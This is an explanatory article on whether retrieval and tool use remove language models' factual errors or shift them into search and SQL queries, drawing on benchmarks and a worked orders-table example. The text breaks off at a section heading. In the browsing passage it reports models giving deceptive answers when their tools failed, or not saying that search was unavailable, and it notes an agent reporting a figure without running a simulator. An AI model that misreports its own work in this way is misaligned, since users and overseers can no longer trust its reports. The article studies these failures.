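# Retrieval and Factual Errors: Does Tool Use Remove Them or Move Them into the Query?

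## Recalling a fact and querying for it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how text tends to continue. It can answer a factual question from memory alone (a closed-book answer), or it can first use retrieval, which means fetching information from outside the model, such as from a database, a document store or the web. Developers add retrieval largely because closed-book answers contain fabricated facts, which are false statements that a model produces from memory with no source behind them. These are usually called "hallucinations", but researchers also use that word for answers that contradict a document the user supplied, which is a reading error.

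A model that uses retrieval does not have to remember the fact, but in many systems it has to write the query that finds it. If the query names the wrong person, month or table column, the result will be a correct answer to a different question. The dispute over tool use and factual errors is about how often retrieval removes an error and how often it moves the error into the query.

### Why a model states false facts fluently

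Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three replies followed the requested format, and none indicated that the date was a guess.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model fits its probabilities to a large collection of text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text rarely misspells. Birthdays follow none. A model can learn from millions of examples what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and still have almost nothing to go on for one particular person. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with judging. Take a mixture, half valid statements and half random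 false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, roughly how far its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text gives no basis for telling true dates from false ones, the misclassification rate approaches one half and the error rate approaches one.

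For facts without a pattern, they derive from this the rule of thumb that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews work that reaches a similar conclusion, that a false continuation can be more probable than the true one when the correct fact is rare in the training text or when different texts express it inconsistently.

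Fabricated facts are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would produce none. Later training could in principle teach a language model to abstain in the same way, but they argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is nine points at t = 0.9. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess under the usual grading, because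 a model whose search finds nothing conclusive still scores better by guessing.

Recall remains far from complete. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. For example, a model with 60 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 36 refusals would score 10%. A low rate therefore means that a model mostly abstains when it lacks the answer, which lowers its coverage, the share of questions it answers at all.

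### Three kinds of retrieval

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes no query, and a separate program finds passages and supplies them with the question. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built such a system, following a common industry pattern, in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. It splits documents into chunks, retrieves the chunks most similar to the question, has another model rerank them, and passes the best to the model that writes the answer. That model's task is now to read the chunks, so its answer depends on the earlier steps. When asked which platform a company called Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019, the system responded that the text did not specify one, because the splitting step had cut off the sentence that named an online booking platform.

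A web search usually requires a tool call, a request that the model writes for another program to execute. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes this in five steps. The application sends the model a question and a list of available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs it; the application sends the output back; and the model writes an answer or makes another call. For a question about the weather in Paris, the call contains the name of a weather function and the argument "Paris". A strict mode makes calls follow the declared format, but a correctly formatted call can still request the weather for Paris, France when the user lives in Paris, Texas.

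Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation shows the same sequence for the question of when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model writes the query "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page, and gives the date with a citation. Before writing a query, the model decides whether to search at all. According to Anthropic, it answers directly when a request concerns established facts, so a model with a search tool still gives closed-book answers. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. A model that writes searches, reads pages and decides what to do next is called a search agent.

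The remaining setting is the database, where text-to-SQL systems translate a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model works from the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns and how they connect, and sometimes from notes on what the values mean. It need not read the records themselves, because the database selects them and adds them up, so the query must capture the full meaning of the question.

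Skill in one setting carries over poorly to another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored models separately on answering from memory, with a search tool, and from supplied documents. Among the models of December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on supplied documents with 74.2% but reached only 63.9% with search. Grok 4 scored 54.7% on documents and 75.3% with search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, but the difference doesn't measure how much search helped, because each part of the benchmark has its own questions.

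### The orders example

A small invented shop makes the database case concrete. Its orders table has four rows, and all the dates are in 2026.

| order_id | status | amount | ordered_on | shipped_on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | completed | 100 | 28 February | 2 March |
| 2 | completed | 200 | 5 March | 7 March |
| 3 | cancelled | 50 | 10 March | never |
| 4 | completed | 300 | 20 March | 2 April |

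A second table, items, lists the articles in each order by order number. It has two rows for order 2 and one row for each of the other orders. The user asks: what was the revenue from completed orders placed in March? The shop counts an order's amount as its revenue. This query gives the answer:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'completed'
  AND ordered_on >= DATE '2026-03-01'
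  AND ordered_on <  DATE '2026-04-01';
```

The database starts with FROM rather than working through these lines from top to bottom. FROM names the table to read, which has four rows. WHERE then tests each row. According to *Table Expressions*, part of the manual for the widely used database system PostgreSQL, a row stays only if the condition is true, so a row is dropped if the condition is false, or unknown because a value is missing. The status condition drops order 3, and the first date condition drops order 1, from 28 February. The second date condition sets the limit at "before 1 April" because "up to 31 March" would miss most of that day if the column also stored the time. Orders 2 and 4 remain.

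The last step is SUM, an aggregate function, which computes a single result from several rows. PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* explains that WHERE selects which rows go into it. Here SUM adds 200 and 300 to get 500.

The query omits the items table because an inner join returns one row for each matching pair of rows from two tables, so joining items to orders would list order 2 twice. The shipping dates are also irrelevant, though a model might easily pick that column. A benchmark would treat this query as the reference query, the human-written query that counts as correct. It would typically grade models by execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as their reference queries on a test database.

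### Where an error can enter

The path from question to answer has six stages, and each admits its own kind of error.

| Stage | In the orders example | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Revenue from completed orders placed in March | Ambiguity: the words allow several readings |
| Query | The SQL above | Query error: the query does not ask what the user asked |
| Source | The orders table | Wrong source: false, outdated or incomplete data |
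| Result | 500 | Missing result: the source holds the fact, but the search does not return it |
| Reading | 500 is the March revenue | Misreading: the model takes the result to mean something else |
| Answer | "Revenue was 500." | Misstatement: the answer changes the finding or adds to it |

Even a system that works perfectly can give the wrong answer when the question is ambiguous. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for last quarter's total sales when the table has one column for gross sales and another for net sales. Either column answers the question as worded. Some companies address this with a semantic layer, a set of approved definitions of business terms and measures that the model must use in its queries.

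A query error may stop the query from running, for instance when it names a column that does not exist, which makes the error obvious. In a silent error, the query runs without an error message and returns a plausible result. Gong and colleagues describe a case from a public benchmark that asks how many women had opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The generated query returned 0, but the right answer was 26. The query used a form of the branch name that matched nothing and searched for the gender "Female" where the database stores "F". Correcting both would have given 23, which is far more believable than 0 but still wrong, because the query also matched client numbers against account numbers. The database executed every version as written. Catching such a query without knowing the right answer requires a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects queries on other grounds.

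It is harder to tell a bad query from a bad search program when searching documents and web pages. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, count a search query as valid if it names the right people or things, aims at relevant information and is specific enough. If a valid query fails to bring back the evidence, they blame the retriever, the program that does the searching. Leung and colleagues found such a failure when the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The retriever ranked the passage with the answer too low because it used "the country" instead of naming the Philippines. Failed searches may also produce no error message. Anthropic's search tool, for example, returns only an empty list when nothing matches.

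A system can misread even the right passages. Leung and colleagues' system received documents about a company in 2018 that did not mention fundraising, and it answered that the company had raised no funds that December, when it should have abstained. Their list of 16 error types excludes faults in the documents themselves, so it would not include an accurate report of a false page, even though the user would still end up with a false belief. Jiao and colleagues, by contrast, have a category for answers that are right in substance but do not exactly match the expected wording, which are failures of grading more than of fact.

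Errors early in the chain also cause later ones, so anyone counting errors has to decide which one to attribute a failure to. Jiao and colleagues attribute each failure to the earliest error, so they count a vague search followed by a careless reading once, as a search error. Another convention would give a different share of query errors from the same transcripts.

### Removed, persisting and introduced errors

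To find out how retrieval affects errors, a tester has to ask a model the same questions with and without retrieval. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model answered it correctly in each condition.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | Right both ways | Introduced error |
| Wrong without retrieval | Removed error | Persisting error |

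Retrieval can remove some errors and introduce others, and comparing error totals shows only the net change. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong from memory and 12 wrong with retrieval. Retrieval may have removed 28 errors and introduced none, or it may have removed 33, left 7 in place and introduced 5.

A persisting error counts as relocated only if its cause is now the query. If 4 of the 7 persisting errors come from wrong queries, 2 from false web pages and 1 from a misread result, then retrieval has removed 33 of the original 40 errors and moved 4 into the query. Both answers to the title question are then partly true of the same system. The 5 introduced errors are a separate drawback. Even if a bad query caused them, they were not relocated, because the model's memory had the right answer.

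Abstentions complicate the count of relocated and introduced errors. No model has the invented shop's March revenue in its memory, so without the database a model can only make up a figure or decline. If it makes one up and then writes a wrong query, it is wrong with and without retrieval, and the error counts as relocated. The same query counts as an introduced error if the model declined, because it is then wrong only with retrieval. A model that learns to abstain when answering from memory will therefore seem to have more introduced errors and fewer relocated ones, even if its queries have not changed.

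## The view that retrieval removes factual errors

The basic argument for retrieval is that a model can copy a population figure from a census table without having learned it. The argument is strongest for facts that models remember poorly, such as birthdays, populations and sales figures. These follow no pattern, so the lower limit that Kalai and colleagues derived for errors from memory is high for them. However, the limit concerns a model that writes from its own probabilities. Once a figure is in the text the model is reading, how often it appeared in training hardly matters.

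In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument about Data Commons, Google's collection of more than 250 billion data points from the United Nations, national census offices and similar bodies. Users ask questions in ordinary language, and a language model translates each one into the database's vocabulary. Because the model does not change the data or write the answer, they write, "there are no fears of hallucinations or similar issues".

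They also trained other language models to send Data Commons short questions, such as how many auto thefts there were in Palo Alto. A program splits the question into a statistical variable and a place, looks both up in the database, fits them into one of a small set of templates and fetches the value. Every figure it can return is in the database, so none can be fabricated. If it picks the wrong variable, it returns a real statistic about something else, which most people would not call a hallucination.

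However, the remark about hallucinations applies only to the translation. The team tested two systems on its own set of 101 questions. In one of them, the program passes whole tables to the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes the answer. The input averaged 38,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model has many chances to misread it.

A database can also return nothing. Data Commons has over 180,000 variables for the United States as a whole and far fewer for most other countries, so some questions have no match. An empty result is a clearer sign of a missing fact than anything available to a closed-book model, but it only helps if the model tells the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company disabled a model's browsing tool or made it return error codes. The older model o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 11% of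 the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of how often a model fails to mention that its search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it more than ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra.

### The same model with and without search

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model with and without search. In November 2026, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* reported this comparison for models asked to find and correct false statements in a text, such as one that named webOS as the operating system instead of Tizen. With search results, the models were better at finding and correcting the errors, and were less often unsure. Strong models gained little. Weaker models gained more, but some still did worse with search than the best models did without it.

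The gains are larger on questions about things that change quickly. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's web search, which reduced the share without a correct answer by 42%. The same model did worse with Tavily (41.0%) and DuckDuckGo (36.1%) than without search. With DuckDuckGo, it failed to answer at least 12.5% of all questions correctly that it had answered correctly from memory, and more if search also removed some errors. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B improved with all three tools, but its best score, 42.4%, was still below GPT-5.4's score without search.

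*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on claims about facts that had changed, such as quarterly revenues and whether a person was still alive. Search raised accuracy by 27.0 to 42.1 percentage points, with the smallest gain for the small model qwen3-8b and the largest for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The models had scored about the same from memory, so the difference in gains probably comes from how well they used the search results. The accuracy figures exclude abstentions, so they do not show whether search also led the models to answer more questions.

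*WildSEEK* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on short factual questions and analytical ones, and found that search "does not meaningfully improve factuality across models". Search also did not reduce the models' tendency to frame answers from an American point of view. The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement with studies that favour search. A model's memory is likely to be wrong about facts that have recently changed, so a test built from such facts gives search more errors to remove than a user's ordinary questions would.

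The FACTS benchmark cannot settle whether retrieval removes factual errors, because its memory and search parts use different questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* nevertheless concludes from the benchmark's scores that all models perform significantly better when they can search.

### OpenAI's browsing tests

Developers' reports from the second half of 2026 on factual errors mostly compare one model with another. The GPT-6 Astra card finds that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. Neither result shows whether the improvement came from better recall or better searching. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for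 Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 tests factual accuracy from memory only, and finds that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

The GPT-5 card from August 2025 is older, but it compares the same five models with browsing on and off. OpenAI used two public sets of prompts. LongFact contains prompts for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore contains prompts for biographies of notable people. For each response, o3 listed all the factual claims, and another copy of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten. The table gives the percentage of false claims without browsing, then with it.

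| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |

With browsing, o4-mini's error rate on biographies fell by 86%, o3's by 76%, and those of the three GPT-5 models by 73%. Error rates on concepts changed little, and o4-mini's rose slightly. The theory of fabricated facts would predict this difference. A biography is full of dates and places that follow no pattern, while many texts explain the same broad concept in similar ways, so a model has little need to look it up.

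The table also shows that error rates depend heavily on the model. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors on biographies (3.7%) than o4-mini or o3 made with browsing (5.1% and 5.7%). On this test, switching from either of those models to gpt-5-thinking reduced errors more than adding browsing did, and doing both reduced them further.

The benchmark rates are lower than the rates in ordinary use. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. There is no matching chart with browsing off, so these figures don't show how many errors browsing removed.

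All of these numbers come from automatic grading. People who checked the grader OpenAI used for the ChatGPT prompts agreed with it on 75% of claims, and OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader had usually caught errors the people missed. The grader also looks things up on the web, so a false page that misleads the model can mislead the grader too, and the error then counts as a correct claim. This would make browsing look better than it is, though it's hard to see how it could account for a fall from 37.7% to 5.1%.

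### Invented sources and unsupported claims

Short questions with a single answer have become too easy for models that search. On SimpleQA, a set of such questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly without the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for the same model with web search. At most 4.9% of its answers were therefore wrong, a drop of at least 88%. SimpleQA's answer key is wrong for an estimated 3% of questions, so retrieval has very few errors left to remove.

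Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim. Except in programming, where the grader looks for invented software packages and functions, each claim then has to pass two checks:

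- whether the cited source exists and the model has given its details correctly (if not, this is a reference failure)
- whether the source supports the claim (if not, this is a content failure).

The grader opens the full text, including PDFs, because a title or search preview is rarely enough for the second check. One example is a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, citing the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but it says the answers "should not change over time", so the claim is a content failure. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated.

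Averaged over the four subjects, web search reduced the rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%, and by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking, from 53.8% to 38.2%. Most of Opus's improvement came from research papers and medical guidelines, where the rate fell from about 85% to under 30%. The rate rose in two cases, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on programming and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases. With 600 programming responses and at most 1,500 legal claims per model, both increases could be due to chance.

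Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the questions on research papers. The last row below is all failures minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims that correctly cite a real source but misstate its contents.

| Share of claims | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
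| Content failure | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Either | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Content failure only | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |

Reference failures fell by 82% for Opus and 77% for GPT-5.2-thinking. This is the study's clearest support for the view, because a model with a search result can copy the title instead of inventing one. Content failures fell by 65% for Opus but only 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking. After finding a paper, the model still has to open it, find the passage that supports the claim and report it accurately.

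As the last row shows, search halved the share of Opus's claims that cite a real source that does not support them. That share barely changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, so nearly all of its improvement came from citing real papers instead of invented ones. Some of its claims may have gone from an invented source to a real one that does not support them, which is arguably worse for a reader who checks only that the source exists.

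Fan and colleagues think the kind of source explains much of this. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedias, which are easier to read and to quote correctly. If they are right, tools that open the full document could prevent many of the remaining content failures.

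A true statement with a misremembered citation counts as hallucinated, and citing papers from memory is much harder than stating facts from memory. The 60.0% without search is therefore not the share of Opus's statements that were false, and part of the fall to 30.2% is an improvement in citing. The grader is reasonably reliable. It agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content checks, though on only about 120 claims.

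Another of their experiments helps explain why search is so useful. They asked short questions about artworks and papers, some made up and others real but obscure. The models often abstained on the made-up items and struggled more with the real ones, perhaps because a few traces of them in the training text led the models to guess. A search can help with the obscure items because sources for them exist.

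### What the totals leave out

A fall in errors does not show where the remaining ones come from. With browsing on, 5.1% of the claims in o4-mini's biographies were false, which could be due to searches for the wrong person, false web pages or careless reading. Testers also can't easily tell which errors persisted and which ones browsing introduced, because a model writes a different biography each time and many claims in one version have no counterpart in the other. A model can also lower its error rate by sticking to safe claims. OpenAI's chart for ChatGPT prompts partly guards against this by including the number of correct claims per response, which was 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3.

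Some of the remaining errors clearly arise after the search. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* includes a controlled test that mixes the page containing the answer with distracting pages. Accuracy was 62.5% with five distractors and 57.8% with twenty, and the position of the right page made no significant difference. Roughly four in ten answers were wrong or missing even though the model already had the page it needed.

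Errors that arise before the model reads the documents are harder to see in a test like the one Fan and colleagues designed. They define a hallucination as a statement supported by neither the model's training nor the documents in front of it, and they deliberately exclude retrieval errors as a separate kind of failure. A correctly cited forecast for Paris, France would pass both checks even if the user had asked from Paris, Texas.

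Outdated sources can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, open-weight models sometimes answered sports questions using only the short previews in search results. Of those 262 answers, 53 were out of date, compared with 1 of the 48 answers that cited a page the model had opened. A grader who checked the 53 outdated answers against the previews could well find them all supported.

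## The view that errors move into the query

According to a rival view, a model that gets real figures from a database still guesses when it writes the query. Asked about revenue, it guesses which column holds the figure, which rows count towards it and what the user means by the word. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, describe this as a shift from fabricating facts to fabricating "structural references", such as column names, joins and filter values that look plausible but do not match the database or the business. Both work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

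On this view, errors move into the query because a database schema leaves out information that the query depends on. A schema may list a column called shipped_on, but it does not record whether the shop dates its revenue by order or by shipment, or whether cancelled orders stay in the table. The model's training covers the usual form of a revenue query but not this shop's practices, just as it covered the format of a birthday but not Adam Kalai's date of birth. The model fills the gaps with a plausible guess instead of abstaining, the database runs the query, and the model reports the result as a fact.

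Rumiantsau and Fokeev saw such guesses when they gave models only the schema of a retailer's database. The data ended in 2009, but the models took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today's date, so their queries returned nothing. One table recorded the stock of every product once a day, and the models often added up all the days, which made the total roughly a thousand times too high.

### Wrong columns and wrong operations

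Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, distinguished schema-based from logic-based errors, a distinction that later work on query errors uses. Schema-based errors occur during schema linking, the stage of writing a query that matches the words of the question to tables, columns and stored values. The next stage, logical synthesis, combines those pieces into a query, and mistakes made there are logic-based. Each class has three types.

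| Class | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-based | Schema contradiction | Looks for the language of a translated card set in a table that does not hold it |
| Schema-based | Attribute overanalysis | Returns the tallest player's height when the question asks only for the name |
| Schema-based | Value misrepresentation | Searches for "blue" where the database stores "Blue" |
| Logic-based | Join redundancy | Joins a third table when two are enough |
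| Logic-based | Clause abuse | Adds a grouping step that the question does not need |
| Logic-based | Mathematical delusion | Calls a function named DIVIDE that does not exist |

Rumiantsau and Fokeev use a narrower version, in which a schema-based error picks the wrong tables or columns, and a logic-based error picks the right ones but uses them incorrectly. Neither version separates silent errors from obvious ones. The search for "blue" is a schema-based error that runs and finds nothing, while the call to DIVIDE is a logic-based error that stops the query. The extra height column hardly matters to a person, who still learns who the tallest player is.

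In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) used the same error types to find out when an error first appears. They broke 500 benchmark questions into series of simpler ones and compared five models' queries with the reference queries at each step. Most types of error were more likely in the final query if the model had already made them in a simpler one. Showing a model its earlier questions and queries generally made it more likely to repeat an error. This would be expected if the model had formed a mistaken idea of the database and kept to it, although Moore and colleagues note that their data cannot establish the cause.

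### Three wrong queries

The invented shop's revenue from completed orders placed in March was 500. Three small changes to the query for that figure each give a different wrong answer.

| Query | Amounts added up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 + 300 | 500 |
| Without the status filter | 200 + 50 + 300 | 550 |
| With the shipping date | 100 + 200 | 300 |
| Joined to the items table | 200 + 200 + 300 | 700 |

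The first wrong query leaves out the condition that the status is "completed". The date conditions still work, so the database keeps the three orders placed in March, including the cancelled one for 50. None of the six types above covers a missing filter, but Pillai (2026) makes it a separate category in *GROUND*, with the example of a car dealer's report that counts warranty repairs as revenue from paying customers.

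The second uses shipped_on instead of ordered_on. Order 1 now counts because it shipped on 2 March, although the customer placed it in February. Order 4 drops out because it shipped on 2 April. This is a schema-based error in the narrower sense. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give a medical example in which a query selects patients by visit date when the question is about diagnosis date.

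The third adds a table that the question does not need:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.status = 'completed'
  AND orders.ordered_on >= DATE '2026-03-01'
  AND orders.ordered_on <  DATE '2026-04-01';
```

The query's columns and conditions are all correct, but the join lists order 2 twice, each time with the full amount of 200, and SUM adds both amounts. Qu and colleagues would call this join redundancy.

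If the model instead writes order_date, a column that does not exist, the query stops with an error message and returns no number. An invented column name is the closest thing in a query to a fabricated fact, and the database rejects it every time. According to *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), 97.6% of the queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the schema failed in this way on an Oracle database. In *TAHOE*, Chen, Song and Li (2026) distinguish errors that break the database's rules, which the database reports, from queries that run but return the wrong data, which can be found only with a known right answer or a person who checks.

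Other tools are less strict than databases. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial web services that programs query for data. One service, which searches for people by job level and company size, found 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error message. When the company size had a hyphen instead of the required comma, the service ignored the size and returned 160,884 people. Across all the tests, services reported an error in all 111 cases where a machine-readable description listed the permitted values or format. Where only a sentence for human readers explained them, 44 of 61 bad calls failed silently. All four authors list an affiliation with Monid, the company whose platform they used for the tests.

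### Why checks of the source succeed

Pillai considers a wrong query worse if it runs than if it fails, because its answer "looks authoritative but is silently wrong". In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) describe wrong queries that run as deceptive because the data they return is often plausible enough to act on.

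The usual defences against fabricated facts do little against a wrong query. One is to check where a number came from. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a system that marks a number as verified only if it can trace the number to an entry in an authoritative source. A made-up revenue figure would fail that test, but the 550 would pass a check that it is the number the database returned. Another defence is to ask again, which can expose a fabricated fact, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, but running the wrong query again returns 550 each time.

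Another defence is a faithfulness test, which compares the answer with the retrieved material. *Language Model Powered Digital Biology with BRAD* (2024) gives a common formula:

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved material supports / all claims in the answer

A faithfulness score measures only how well an answer matches the retrieved material. If the material is the number 550 and the answer is "Revenue was 550", the score is 1 out of 1, even if that figure is wrong. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) therefore scores faithfulness and correctness separately. The same problem arises with documents. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a research agent can get a high score while citing the wrong sources, because the test measures only whether each claim follows from the source the agent chose.

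Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 write queries for 100 benchmark questions. In 84 cases the final answer followed from the query the model had run, but only 20 queries returned the same results as the reference queries. At least 64 answers therefore followed from their queries but were wrong by the benchmark's standard. Some of these may have been right in substance, because the standard is strict and can reject a result for something like an extra column.

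A check has to compare the query with the question to catch the 550. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for auditing financial reports written by AI agents, records each number's exact place in the source and, separately, the company, quantity and period that the report says the number describes. The 300 from the shipping-date query has a sound source but is described wrongly, since it is the revenue from completed orders that the shop shipped in March. Whether people compare the query with the question on their own is an empirical question.

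### Whether the number of errors stays the same

Errors in the query need not be as numerous as the errors that retrieval removes, although the word "moving" suggests they are. The three mistakes above come from three choices: whether to filter by status, which date to use and whether to join the items table. That makes eight possible queries, of which one is correct, though two of the others also return 500 by coincidence. A blind guess would produce the correct query one time in eight. The model has a clue to the correct query, because the word "placed" points to ordered_on, but nothing in its memory points to 500.

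If the model gets each choice right 95% of the time, and the choices are independent, it gets all three right about 86% of the time (0.95³). If a question requires ten such choices, it gets them all right only about 60% of the time. So the share of errors that reappear should depend on how many choices the query requires and how clearly the schema and the question determine them.

Some fabricated facts also still appear in the answer rather than the query. In *Grid-Mind* (2026), which tests models that run power-grid simulations, DeepSeek-R1 was supposed to run the simulator to find how much power one point on the grid could take. It answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulator, and the verified limit was 3.9 MW. In Li and colleagues' tests, the agents invented a figure in 12% of the cases where a service had failed silently.

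A weaker form of the view could still be true. It claims only that queries cause a large share of the remaining errors and that these errors are harder to detect, and it doesn't require one query error for every fabricated fact. The first claim can be tested by counting errors in databases and searches. The second rests partly on the example of the 550, which shows that a source check can fail but not how often people or programs would be misled.

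### Questions with more than one right reading

Some apparent query errors start with the user's question. Alrashed and colleagues found a benchmark question asking for the most popular state "in terms of commodities distribution". "Popular" could mean the most shipments or the largest volume, and the two readings give different answers. A human analyst would have the same difficulty. Rumiantsau and Fokeev note that human experts answered 72.4% of the questions in the BIRD benchmark correctly on their own, and 93.0% with a short hint about what the terms and values meant. GPT-4 gained about as much from the hints, improving from 34.9% to 54.9%. It seems wrong to blame the model for errors caused by missing information that an expert would also need.

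The reply is that an analyst can ask what a question means, while a model usually picks one reading without saying so. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested this with 1,800 questions that they had made ambiguous, contradictory or unanswerable, along with the sound originals. With ordinary instructions, 16 models recognised the flaw in 32% of cases on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 49%. When the instructions warned that a question might contain errors, the models spotted most contradictions but only 24% of the ambiguities. For example, if a user asks about a "person with id 5" and the database has no table of persons, a model may assume that the user means an actor and write the query. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test, in which a 32-billion-parameter model answered all 16 ambiguous questions outright.

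Stronger instructions helped the models recognise flawed questions but led them to write queries for fewer sound ones. When Lin and colleagues told the models that every question was flawed, the models recognised 93% of the flaws but wrote queries for only 52% of the sound questions, down from 99%. The causes of the remaining failures also changed. Unsupported assumptions accounted for 81% of the failures examined under ordinary instructions but 31% under the strongest instructions, where 58% came from reading too much into partial evidence, such as a few example values.

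This reply is partly convincing. The question was ambiguous, but the model answered without stating its assumption. An answer such as "Revenue was 550, including cancelled orders" would let the user catch the mistake.

### Right answers that a query spoils

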